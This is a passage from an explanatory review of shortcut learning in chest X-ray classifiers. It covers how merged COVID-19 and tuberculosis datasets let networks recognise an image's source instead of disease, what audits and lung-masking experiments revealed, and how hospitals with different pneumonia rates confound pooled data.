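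The resulting scores were high. COVID-Net, one of the first networks designed for the task, classified 93.3% of its test images correctly (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022, *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*). Its developers trained and tested it on COVIDx, a merged collection they had built themselves. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays. Those that used ResNet and DenseNet, two standard families of image network, reported accuracies from 88% to 99%.

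Many of the new collections also overlapped. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) lists two that consist of GitHub images with new annotations. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other collections and reissued under a new name. In one paper they reviewed, the researchers reported an external test on a collection that already contained both of their training sets.

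### Children as controls for adults

Many of these studies used children aged one to five as controls. The children's images come from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in southern China. *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell, 2023) gives the total as 5,863, but the parts it lists add up to 5,856 (4,273 pneumonia and 1,583 normal). Many researchers know the collection as Mooney, after the user who reposted it on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions.

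Roberts and colleagues found that 16 of the 61 papers they reviewed in detail used the Guangzhou images as controls, often without mentioning that the patients were children. In the reference lists of Arias-Garzón and colleagues, about 20 of 46 papers used the Guangzhou images. Most of those 20 took their COVID-19 images from the GitHub collection, whose patients were 54 years old on average.

A toddler's ribcage is much smaller than an adult's, and an X-ray of a small child often includes other parts of the body. A network can learn to separate the two groups by size without detecting any disease. Roberts and colleagues say that a model trained this way is "merely detecting children vs. adults".

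Badola and colleagues trained two networks to separate the GitHub COVID-19 images from the Guangzhou pneumonia images. One of them, MobileNetV2, classified every validation image correctly. They then tested it on 31 COVID-19 images from GitHub and 310 pneumonia images from other sources, mostly the National Institutes of Health, and its accuracy fell to 41%. It correctly labelled 30 of the 31 COVID-19 images, but it also labelled 201 of the 310 pneumonia images COVID-19. The accuracy of the second network, ResNet-18, fell from 99.5% to 24%. Evidently the networks had learned to recognize Guangzhou images and labelled most others COVID-19.

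The children's ages cannot fully explain the high scores. When Badola and colleagues replaced the Guangzhou controls with pneumonia images from CheXpert, the Stanford collection, MobileNetV2 again scored 100% in validation. It then labelled all 341 test images COVID-19, for an accuracy of 9%.

They tried to fix this by choosing controls that looked more like the GitHub images. They plotted the images so that similar ones lay close together, and dropped Guangzhou and CheXpert because their images formed separate clusters. This makes the task harder, but the two classes still come mostly from different collections. All the COVID-19 images in the new benchmark come from the GitHub collection, but only 28 of the 1,076 training controls do.

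The Guangzhou collection does not have this fault when used alone, because one hospital supplied both the pneumonia and the normal images. Its weakness, like that of Montgomery and Shenzhen, is that every control is healthy. Hibi and colleagues, who used it to study labelling errors, tested their networks only on held-out images from the same collection. These tests cannot show whether a network would recognise pneumonia in adults, or in children at another hospital.

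### Complete source confounding

When every diseased image comes from one source and every control from another, the source predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, describe the 2020 benchmarks as close to this worst case of confounding.

An algorithm cannot remove complete confounding. One family of methods, unsupervised domain adaptation, trains a network to use only features that do not reveal the source of an image. Suppose that a feature is equally common in both sources. If one source contains all the patients and the other all the controls, that feature is also equally common in patients and controls, so it cannot help to tell them apart. The method would therefore discard real signs of COVID-19, such as hazy patches in both lungs, along with the arrows and the lettering. Joseph Janizek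 told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that such techniques work for weaker associations but not for a perfect one. (Weaker associations, in which each hospital has some patients of both kinds, cause the trouble with pooled pneumonia images discussed later.)

### The audit by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee

DeGrave and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) rebuilt a typical benchmark to examine it. Their Dataset I combines 408 COVID-19 images of 262 patients from the GitHub collection with 112,120 control images of 30,805 patients from the National Institutes of Health's ChestX-ray14.

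They also made Dataset II, which they expected to be fairer. Its 1,596 COVID-19 images of 1,015 patients come from BIMCV-COVID-19+, a collection from the Valencia region of Spain. Its 96,270 controls, from 63,939 patients, come from PadChest, which the same research team published using images from a hospital in that region. The two sources still differ, since PadChest covers one hospital in earlier years and BIMCV-COVID-19+ covers several hospitals during the pandemic.

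DeGrave and colleagues used a DenseNet-121, a common choice in the 2020 papers, pretrained on everyday photographs. They trained it separately on each dataset and tested it on held-out images from that dataset and on images from the other one. The AUROCs below are averages over several training runs with different random splits, and the loss in the last column is calculated relative to the chance level of 0.5.

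| Training data | Internal AUROC | External AUROC | Loss of the part above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |

DeGrave and colleagues write that the network trained on Dataset I loses half of its performance when it is tested on Dataset II. That is right if performance means the score above chance, which falls from 0.492 to 0.26. The result for Dataset II surprised them more, because taking both classes from one region had not prevented the problem.

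They also tested other possible causes of the drop on new data. A very large network might be unusually prone to picking up accidental features, so they tried AlexNet, an older and simpler network, and a logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features. The drop was no smaller with either. The original network also predicted 14 findings besides COVID-19, and removing those did not shrink the drop.

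The third possibility was a spectrum effect. Journals print X-rays that show signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels come from laboratory tests, and many people who test positive have a normal X-ray. A network could have learned the real signs of the disease and still fail on patients whose X-rays show none. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 on it. The gap persisted, which leaves shortcuts as the best explanation.

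### Finding the shortcuts

To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues first made heat maps called saliency maps. Their method blends an image step by step with control images from the training set and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letter that radiographers place on an image to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of this letter differs between the collections. The maps also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. In one COVID-19 image, only the diaphragm was highlighted.

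They then trained two networks to redraw images. One altered control images until a separate network could no longer distinguish them from real COVID-19 images, and the other did the reverse. The training also required that an image come back unchanged after passing through both, which discourages needless alterations. Lungs became hazier when control images were redrawn as COVID-19 images, and clearer in the other direction. Haziness is a genuine sign of the disease, so a network can learn it from these data. But the redrawing also added or removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders.

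DeGrave and colleagues found that the original classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class. The classifiers therefore depended on features that the redrawing had changed. Because the redrawing had altered both the lungs and the lettering, this result does not show whether the classifiers relied on the lungs, the lettering or both.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of side markers by swapping them between one COVID-19 image and one control. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the control rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The probability for the COVID-19 image fell only from above 99.99% to about 99%, so the network still classified it as positive.

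For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the COVID-19 image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the control's score as much. In another control image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tend to be in the COVID-19 images. This raised the network's estimated chance of COVID-19 from about one in 80,000 to just under 1%. These edits used single images, so they show that the network responds to such features, but not how often a feature decides the result.

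### Shortcuts that survive an external test

DeGrave and colleagues warn that the external AUROC of 0.76 could still overstate how well the network detects COVID-19, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. If men were more likely than women to test positive in both places, a network that recognised a patient's sex would score higher in both tests. The researchers trained networks to predict sex, and to predict whether the beam had entered through the front or the back of the chest, and these networks also performed well on the other dataset. The difference in patients' positioning appeared there too. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from detecting the disease.

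A large drop in score on an external test is therefore good evidence of a shortcut, while a small drop is weak evidence that there is none. The test is more informative when the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label in the new data.

### Swapping the sources between the classes

Dhont and colleagues deliberately built datasets that took each class from a different collection. Their strict dataset comes from a single image bank, BIMCV, with X-rays from 11 medical centres in the Valencia region taken between February and April 2020. They kept only images of patients who had a laboratory test on the same day, and the controls include normal X-rays and other kinds of pneumonia. Their second dataset was a version of COVIDx, whose controls all come from the RSNA pneumonia set and whose COVID-19 images come from five other collections. They made two more datasets by combining the COVID-19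 images from each dataset with the controls from the other.

The evaluation covered COVID-Net and four general-purpose networks. Each test set had 300 COVID-19 images and 300 controls. The table gives sensitivity and precision, the share of flagged images that are COVID-19. Random guessing would give a precision of about 0.5 on these test sets. COVID-Net appears only in the COVIDx row because its developers had released it already trained. The last two columns use the opposite test set. Networks trained on BIMCV are tested on COVIDx and vice versa, and for the two mixed datasets, the sources of the COVID-19 images and the controls are swapped.

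| Training positives | Training controls | Precision, same sources | Sensitivity, same sources | Precision, opposite test set | Sensitivity, opposite test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV | BIMCV | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
| COVIDx | COVIDx | 0.96–0.99 | 0.77–0.87 | 0.55–0.61 | 0.41–0.55 |
| BIMCV | COVIDx | 0.94–0.98 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.30–0.44 | 0.42–0.80 |
| COVIDx | BIMCV | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.10–0.32 | 0.04–0.08 |

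The last row is the clearest evidence of source confounding in these studies. The networks were trained on COVIDx patients and BIMCV controls, then tested on BIMCV patients and COVIDx controls. One of them, VGG19, flagged roughly 15 of the 300 patients and 135 of the 300 controls as having COVID-19. A network that was only guessing would flag both groups about equally often. VGG19 did worse because it was recognising the collection, and the test set reversed which collection supplied the patients and which supplied the controls.

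The first row is the most useful to a hospital. When both classes come from one image bank, the networks miss about a third or more of the COVID-19 patients, but they perform about as well on COVIDx images as on BIMCV images. When Dhont and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of patients, precision in the cross-dataset tests was between 0.51 and 0.58, hardly better than flagging everyone. They judged this too low for screening.

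### Keeping only the lungs

Removing everything outside the lungs, including lettering and borders, does not remove every shortcut. Dhont and colleagues used software to find the lungs and set every other pixel to zero before training and testing. The networks trained on COVIDx still had a precision of at least 0.95 on COVIDx and no more than 0.63 on BIMCV. Dhont and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to overall differences in pixel values, such as contrast and noise, which persisted although they had resized all the images and evened out their brightness in the same way.

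This is compatible with the marker experiment of DeGrave and colleagues. Side markers can sway a network strongly when they are present, and when they are absent the network can use the contrast instead. In a completely confounded dataset, every difference between the collections is a possible shortcut, so removing them one at a time may never end. The outline of the masked lungs also still reveals their size and shape. (The opposite experiment, in which researchers hide the lungs and keep the rest, is the subject of the next section.)

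In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) came to a similar result by cropping. They avoided images copied from publications and took COVID-19 cases from hospitals in Spain, Germany and Arkansas. All their controls had pneumonia, which they expected to be the hardest condition to tell from COVID-19. They cropped each image to a rectangle around the lungs and trained a ResNet-50 with one source for each class.

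With German COVID-19 images and National Institutes of Health pneumonia images, the AUROC was 1.00 on held-out images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. With both classes from the Valencia region, the scores were 0.96 and 0.63. The gap was smaller for the Valencia images, as one would expect if more similar sources offer fewer or weaker shortcuts.

These controls were all sick, so this network would have gotten a perfect score on a test with sick controls, the kind that exposed the flaws in the tuberculosis models in the previous section. Sick controls don't remove source confounding if they come from a different hospital than the COVID-19 cases.

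Ben Ahmed and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by continuing the training with 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert. The network improved on those two sources, but the researchers caution that they had not shown that it was learning medically relevant features. Each class again came from its own source, so the network could have improved by learning to recognise the two new collections.

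### Patients and controls from the same hospitals

DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, had both kinds of images from each of two hospitals in Lombardy, Italy. They trained ten ResNet-50 networks on X-rays from 250 COVID-19 patients and 250 controls, and averaged the networks' outputs.

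The AUROC was 0.89 in cross-validation, in which each image takes a turn as test data. It was 0.81 on 110 patients admitted to one of the hospitals the following week. All 110 had suspected COVID-19, which laboratory tests confirmed in 74. The classifier's sensitivity was 80% and its specificity 81%. Two radiologists who read the same images without clinical information both had a sensitivity of 64%, with specificities of 78% and 86%.

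The hospital that supplied the 110 test patients also took its training controls from people with suspected COVID-19 who tested negative. The other hospital's controls were people X-rayed in the same weeks of 2019 whose reports mentioned no lung abnormality. Its staff took 87 of its 115 COVID-19 images at the bedside, but only 16 of its 115 control images. A network could have used the view as a shortcut on that hospital's images, so the 0.89 may be too high. The 0.81 is a better guide because every test image was a bedside X-ray taken at one hospital in one week. That score is well below the 0.99 from the confounded benchmarks, but a doctor could use it.

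### How widespread the problem was

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers from January to October 2020 on diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 and examined in detail the 61 that documented their methods well enough. They judged that none of the models had potential clinical use. Of the 37 papers that used deep learning, 29 did not test their models on external data. In 45 of the 61 papers, patient selection carried a high risk of bias.

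The faulty models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since most doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Arias-Garzón and colleagues checked 19 COVID-19 collections for possible sources of bias, including patients' age and sex, the X-ray machine, and the cables and tubes used in intensive care. They counted a collection as biased when it did not report an attribute, so some of their entries reflect missing information rather than a known imbalance. They marked the GitHub collection for only one kind of bias, the variety of machines. Combining it with the Guangzhou images added mismatches in age and geography, and there were nearly nine Guangzhou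 images for each one from GitHub.

They also trained a network on the GitHub collection alone, using its few other cases as controls, and kept each patient's images together in either the training set or the test set. They report 96.19% accuracy on the complete dataset, but that includes the 704 training images, on which they report 100%. The network must therefore have classified about 129 of the 162 test images correctly, or 80%. By their analysis, the false-positive rate was 5.1% for patients who had not been in intensive care and 1.1% for those who had.

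### The same construction in tuberculosis

Researchers had merged collections in this way before the pandemic, and DeGrave and colleagues cite a 2017 tuberculosis study by Lakhani and Sundaram as an example. In *Reliable Tuberculosis Detection using Chest X-ray with Deep Learning, Segmentation and Visualization*, Rahman, Khandakar and colleagues (2020) combined 700 tuberculosis images with 3,500 normal ones, and enough detail is published to work out how much the merging alone could contribute to the classifier's scores.

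| Source | Tuberculosis | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery and Shenzhen | 394 | 406 |
| Belarus | 306 | 0 |
| RSNA pneumonia set | 0 | 3,094 |

The Belarus images come from a study of drug resistance, so all 169 patients had tuberculosis. The source alone determines the label for 3,400 of the 4,200 images (81%), so the confounding is nearly complete.

A classifier that identified the three sources perfectly but used no signs of tuberculosis could reach 90.6% accuracy by labelling every Belarus image tuberculosis and every other image normal. Its only errors would be the 394 tuberculosis images from Montgomery and Shenzhen. If it gave Belarus images a score of 1, Montgomery and Shenzhen images 0.5, and RSNA images 0, its AUROC would be 0.967. Of the 2,450,000 pairs of one tuberculosis image and one normal image, the tuberculosis image would score higher in 2,290,036, and the other 159,964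 would be ties, each counted as half.

Rahman and colleagues report a best accuracy of 97.07% on whole images and 99.9% on images that software had cut down to the lungs. Both figures exceed 90.6%, so the networks did learn something that separates the classes within Montgomery and Shenzhen, but most of the accuracy was available without it. Rahman and colleagues treat the improvement on the cut-down images, and heat maps centred on the lungs, as evidence that the networks rely on the right region. The masking experiment of Dhont and colleagues suggests otherwise, because the lungs alone still carried enough contrast and noise to identify the source.

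### Merged collections still on offer

The merged and mismatched collections are still easy to get. The 2026 review by Matsuo and colleagues lists the Guangzhou images among the public datasets. PyHealth, a library for machine learning in medicine, includes a loader for the COVID-19 Radiography Database, a merged set on Kaggle. Neither source includes a count of the studies from 2025 and 2026 that train on them.

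PyHealth's documentation lists the sources of the Radiography Database's images. The COVID-19 class has 2,473 images from a Spanish collection, 183 from a German medical school, 559 from a mixture of websites and social media, and 400 from GitHub. Of the normal images, 8,851 come from the RSNA set and 1,341 from another set on Kaggle. No listed collection supplies both COVID-19 and normal images, so source is completely confounded with class when a classifier is trained to separate the two.

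## Classifying chest X-rays with the lungs hidden

Dhont and colleagues blacked out everything except the lungs, and their networks could still tell the collections apart. The opposite experiment is to black out the lungs and keep the rest. Pneumonia, tuberculosis and COVID-19 show mainly in the lungs, so the AUROC of a classifier that has learned one of these diseases should fall to about 0.5. Any score above that comes from something outside the hidden area. The test needs only the original images, not data from a second hospital. Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021) named their version "ROI Hide-and-Seek" (ROI means region of interest) in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*.

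A researcher can train a new network on the masked images, which measures how well the rest of the image predicts the label in that dataset. A researcher can also take a network trained on whole images and mask only the test images, which measures how much that network relies on the lungs. The results can differ because a network trained on whole images might ignore a shortcut at the borders, or might do badly on masked images only because it has never seen an image with a blacked-out region.

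### A black square over the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, applied the test to find out whether a network could tell which collection an image came from without seeing the lungs. At the time, most COVID-19 benchmarks took their diseased images from the GitHub collection and their controls from elsewhere. The experiment used 144 images from GitHub and far more from the National Institutes of Health, CheXpert and the Guangzhou children's collection.

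They scaled each image so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels, then covered the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide. On a square image, this hides 69% of the area and leaves a frame 30 pixels wide. They trained AlexNet on these masked images. DeGrave and colleagues also tried this older and simpler network.

The AUROC was 0.999 for every pair of collections that did not include GitHub. The lowest score was 0.93, for GitHub against the National Institutes of Health. Maguolo and Nanni suspected that the network was using the proportions of the images, or the strong contrast of the CheXpert images. They evened out the contrast, trimmed the top and bottom of each image, and used a 240-pixel square. The scores then ranged from 0.92 to 0.997.

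Maguolo and Nanni recommend reporting every COVID-19 result based on the GitHub collection beside the score of a classifier trained only to detect the source. They regard their own figures as a minimum, because the square that covers the lungs also hides any marks of the source in the middle of the image.

In a further experiment, they trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from all others, leaving one control collection out of training. They then tested it on that collection and unseen GitHub images. The black square was apparently still in place, so a network without shortcuts should have had an AUROC of about 0.5. The AUROC was 0.68 when they left out the National Institutes of Health images and 0.62 for CheXpert. For Guangzhou it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how they had divided the GitHub images.

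An AUC of 0.36 means the network gave the Guangzhou control a higher COVID-19 score than the GitHub image in 64% of pairs. The network had learned what the two control collections used in training looked like, and it labelled nearly everything else COVID-19. The GitHub images come from many hospitals, and some resemble images from the National Institutes of Health or CheXpert, so the network gave those a lower COVID-19 score. The Guangzhou images, which are of children, resemble neither collection and scored high. Badola and colleagues' networks made the same mistake on whole images.

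### Growing and removing a lung mask

A fixed square hides the same area in every patient, so in some patients part of the lungs sticks out. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) instead used lung masks, which are outlines of the lungs that a separate network drew for each image. They applied the masks to pneumonia images and controls from three collections, which they kept separate at first.

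They ran two series of experiments on images 256 pixels wide, training the classifier on each version. The first series began with only the lungs visible and widened the mask in steps of 10 to 40 pixels to reveal more background. The second began with the whole image and hid a growing part of the lungs until none was left. If a dataset had no bias, the score would stay level in the first series, because the lungs already contain the signs of disease, and would fall to 0.5 in the second.

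| Collection | Pneumonia images | Controls | AUROC as background is added | AUROC with the lungs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 2,320 | 6,790 | Rises steadily | About 0.88 |
| RSNA | 6,012 | 20,672 | Rises, but less | 0.79 |
| CheXpert | 992 | 4,878 | Level | About 0.74 |

Hiding the lungs shows whether the background alone can predict the label. Adding background to the lungs raises the score only if the background contains information that the lungs do not. In PadChest, the background predicted the label alone and also raised the score when added to the lungs. In CheXpert, it predicted the label alone but did not raise the score when added, so the lungs and background probably contained the same information. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues conclude that the CheXpert bias lies in the whole image. A difference in exposure or contrast would have that effect.

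Testing whether a classifier's score changes when background is added can miss a serious fault. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues also built two mixed datasets, one adding 3,886 RSNA pneumonia images to CheXpert and the other comparing 424 COVID-19 images from GitHub with CheXpert controls. In the COVID-19 set, image source and diagnosis are completely confounded, yet the score stayed level when background was added, as it would with an unbiased dataset. The problem showed only when the lungs were hidden and the score hardly fell.

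A mask can itself reveal the label. Pneumonia blurs the edge of the lung, so the network that draws the outlines may make more mistakes on diseased images, and a classifier could learn to recognise those mistakes. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues checked this on PadChest by replacing the outlines with rectangles the size of the lungs, and the results did not differ significantly. They did not report the same check for the other two collections. They say that poor outlines may explain some of the variation on the RSNA images, which were the hardest to outline.

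### Five versions of the PadChest images

PadChest comes from a single hospital, so its 0.88 cannot result from taking patients and controls from different places. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, examined the collection more closely. They used 93,203 frontal images and five labels: pneumonia, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung (effusion) and collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis). They prepared five versions of each image:

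- the full image
- the image without the lungs, cut along their outline
- the image without the rectangle that encloses the lungs
- only the lungs, cut along their outline
- only the rectangle that encloses the lungs

They trained a DenseNet-121 on each version and tested it on all five. Even when training and testing both left out the whole rectangle, which removes much of the image, the network had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for effusion.

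A simple statistical model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view scored 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.72 for effusion and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. A network can estimate all three inputs from the borders of an image, but the networks scored higher than this model, so they must also have used other information.

For all five conditions, the network trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. In their 2024 preprint, Sourget and colleagues report that its AUROC for effusion was 0.86 without the lungs and 0.47 with only the lungs. It scored 0.91 with the whole rectangle visible, which also includes much of the heart and the edges of the lungs.

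Effusion is the weakest evidence of a shortcut here because the fluid collects around the lung, so an outline of the lung may leave it out. Hiding the lung would then leave the disease visible, and showing only the lung would remove it. This does not explain the network's score for pneumonia on lungs alone, which was also close to chance or below it, because pneumonia is in the lung itself.

The 0.74 for pneumonia is well below the 0.88 that Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues found in the same collection. The two studies used different networks, masks and controls. Del Tejo Catalá's group compared pneumonia patients with healthy people, while Sourget and colleagues compared them with everyone else in the collection, many of whom were ill. Sick controls, like pneumonia patients, are likely to be old, to have devices fitted or to be lying in bed, so these features are less useful for telling the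 two groups apart.

Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 of the images, 15 in each version. The 30 images with the lungs hidden contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart, which can be seen without the lungs. The networks were therefore using features that a trained reader does not use or cannot see. This was a small study with one reader, who was not told the X-ray view and also found the full images difficult.

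The networks trained without the lungs did badly on 22,004 images from ChestX-ray14, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for those trained on full images. This fits the idea that shortcuts often work in only one dataset. However, the ChestX-ray14 images were all unmasked, so the networks trained on masked images were also being tested on an unfamiliar kind of image. Networks trained on only the outlined lungs scored 0.53 to 0.60, hardly better than those trained without the lungs.

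### Naming the collection from the heart and lungs

Cropping off the borders might remove the irrelevant information they contain. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) tested how much information about an image's source would remain after cropping. They took 100,000 frontal images from each of four collections (ChestX-ray8, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest), converted them to the same file format and size, and kept each patient's images together in either the training or the test set. They then trained networks to identify which collection an image came from, a task on which random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

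A ResNet-50 identified which collection an image came from with 98.96% accuracy when everything but the heart, the lungs and the large vessels beside them was blacked out. Its accuracy was 99.28% on images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, so removing the rest of the rectangle made almost no difference.

Dack and Dai then tested which image features the network was using. When they cut the heart-and-lung images into patches and shuffled them, the score was still 96%, so the overall arrangement of the chest hardly mattered. When they shuffled every pixel separately, it fell to 58%. This destroys texture but keeps the mix of light and dark, which was evidently enough for the network to do far better than guessing. Blurring the images and shifting their brightness during training lowered the score by only a few points. Dack and Dai conclude that the bias comes mainly from pixel intensity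 and texture, which every part of an image shares.

The organ outlines were also informative. A ResNet-50 given only these outlines, drawn as thin white lines on a black background, was right 88.6% of the time. The outlines differed between datasets. For example, PadChest lungs filled more of the image than CheXpert lungs, with the left lung covering 16.8% on average against 12.2%. A lung-shaped hole in an X-ray can give a classifier the same clue about lung size.

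The earlier *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) reported more encouraging results for cropping. The team trained networks to tell the GitHub collection from the RSNA set. Keeping only the lungs lowered the best F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, from 0.93 to 0.78. They had about 1,700 training images against Dack and Dai's hundreds of thousands, which may be why their networks were worse at recognising the source.

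Cropping also lowered the best F1 score for COVID-19, from 0.94 to 0.83. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that the networks had been using the words "AP Portable", which some mobile machines print on X-rays of patients too ill to stand. A lower score after cropping is hard to interpret because a mask can remove real signs as well as shortcuts. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) also reports its best average AUROC, 0.794, for a network trained on uncropped images.

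This does not mean that disease classifiers trained on one of these collections are wrong. Recognising an image's source helps a network only if the source predicts the label. The source predicted the label completely in the COVID-19 benchmarks, and it does so partly when hospitals with different disease rates pool their images.

### When a high score is not a shortcut

If a classifier scores well with the lungs hidden, the rest of the image predicts the label in that dataset. This may not be due to a fault in the dataset, and a network trained on whole images may not use those regions.

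Some of the remaining information may be real signs of disease. An enlarged heart lies between the lungs, and fluid may lie just outside the mask. The heart, vessels and diaphragm also obscure about 15% of the lung in the standard frontal view, according to *A review on lung boundary detection in chest X-rays*. Pneumonia behind the heart can show through the heart's shadow, in an area that most lung masks leave uncovered.

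Using a larger mask mostly resolves this objection. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a region drawn around the lungs and heart with a small margin. On average, this region contained 99.0% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal in CheXpert images, 98.0% in VinDr-CXR images and 96.3% in images from the National Institutes of Health. If a classifier still scores well with that region hidden, real signs of disease are unlikely to be the main reason.

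Some shortcuts, such as posture and medical devices, also go together with illness in an ordinary hospital. Sourget and colleagues found that one network used both pacemakers and the heart itself to recognise an enlarged heart. Patients with a pacemaker are more likely to have an enlarged heart, so the shortcut would often work elsewhere too. It would fail for a patient whose enlarged heart has not yet been treated.

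### What hiding the lungs cannot find

A score near 0.5 is evidence against misleading cues only in the part of the image that remains visible. Sourget and colleagues ran the same experiment on photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. With the disc hidden, networks scored 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, so the dataset seemed free of such cues.

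They then took networks trained on images showing only the disc and enlarged the visible area around it in only the glaucoma images. The AUROC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. The networks were responding to the size of the visible area, though the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Hiding the disc could not have revealed this shortcut because the shortcut was inside the hidden region.

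Hiding the lungs cannot reveal a spectrum effect either, such as the one in the tuberculosis collections whose only controls are healthy people. The pale patches that mislead a classifier there are in the lungs, so with the lungs hidden it would score about 0.5, the same as a sound classifier. The test could also miss a source signal spread through the lungs, such as the one Dack and Dai found, if the visible border is too narrow for the network to learn from.

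### Hiding only the abnormality

Researchers have since used smaller masks to test vision-language models that answer questions about an X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used 452 questions about abnormalities that radiologists had marked with a box. They blacked out the box and counted how many of each model's correct answers changed. They also blacked out an area of the same size in a far corner, because any black patch might change a model's answers.

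| Model | Correct answers changed, box hidden | Correct answers changed, corner hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 0.9% |

Hiding the marked area changed more answers than hiding the corner, but most correct answers stayed correct. This is partly because the right answer to all 452 questions was yes. A language model given no image got 91.8% right. Some abnormalities also had more than one box, and the other boxes stayed visible. But even for the 276 images with a single box, only 7% to 38% of answers changed.

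When Lotfinia and colleagues instead swapped in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label, these four systems changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers. If the labels were right, the systems should have changed all of those answers.

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports a similar test on several kinds of medical image. Nine models reported the abnormality in 41.1% to 61.6% of images from which the researchers had erased it, but never in a blank image. The models were therefore responding to something else in the picture. A small model trained on matched altered images made this mistake only 9.6% of the time, and correctly reported the abnormality in 84.9% of the images that showed it. This training made the model's answers depend more on the abnormality, but did not make the model better at finding abnormalities in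 unedited images.

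## Pooling pneumonia images from hospitals with different disease rates

In the COVID-19 benchmarks, each class came from its own collection, so an image's source always revealed its label. In most pooled datasets, every hospital supplies both patients and controls, but in different proportions, so a network that recognises the hospital can guess the label better than chance. How much better depends on how many patients and controls each hospital supplies, and a 2018 pneumonia study reports enough of these counts to calculate it.

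### Three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 frontal X-rays from three US hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120 (the ChestX-ray14 images), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and Indiana University's patient care network 3,807. The share of images labeled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

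They trained three DenseNet-121 models, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept each patient's images together in either the training or the test set, and used the Indiana images only as an external test. The table gives the AUROCs for pneumonia.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
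| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled network's internal score of 0.931 overstates its advantage over the networks trained and tested at one hospital, which scored 0.750 and 0.802. When tested on each hospital's images separately, the pooled network scored 0.733 and 0.805, about the same as the other two. Its score at Indiana was 0.815, the best of the three, so pooling may have helped a little, but this is well below 0.931.

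### What the hospital alone is worth

After outside review, Zech and colleagues added a rule that ignores the image and ranks each X-ray by the average pneumonia rate of the hospital it came from. This rule scored 0.861 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test set.

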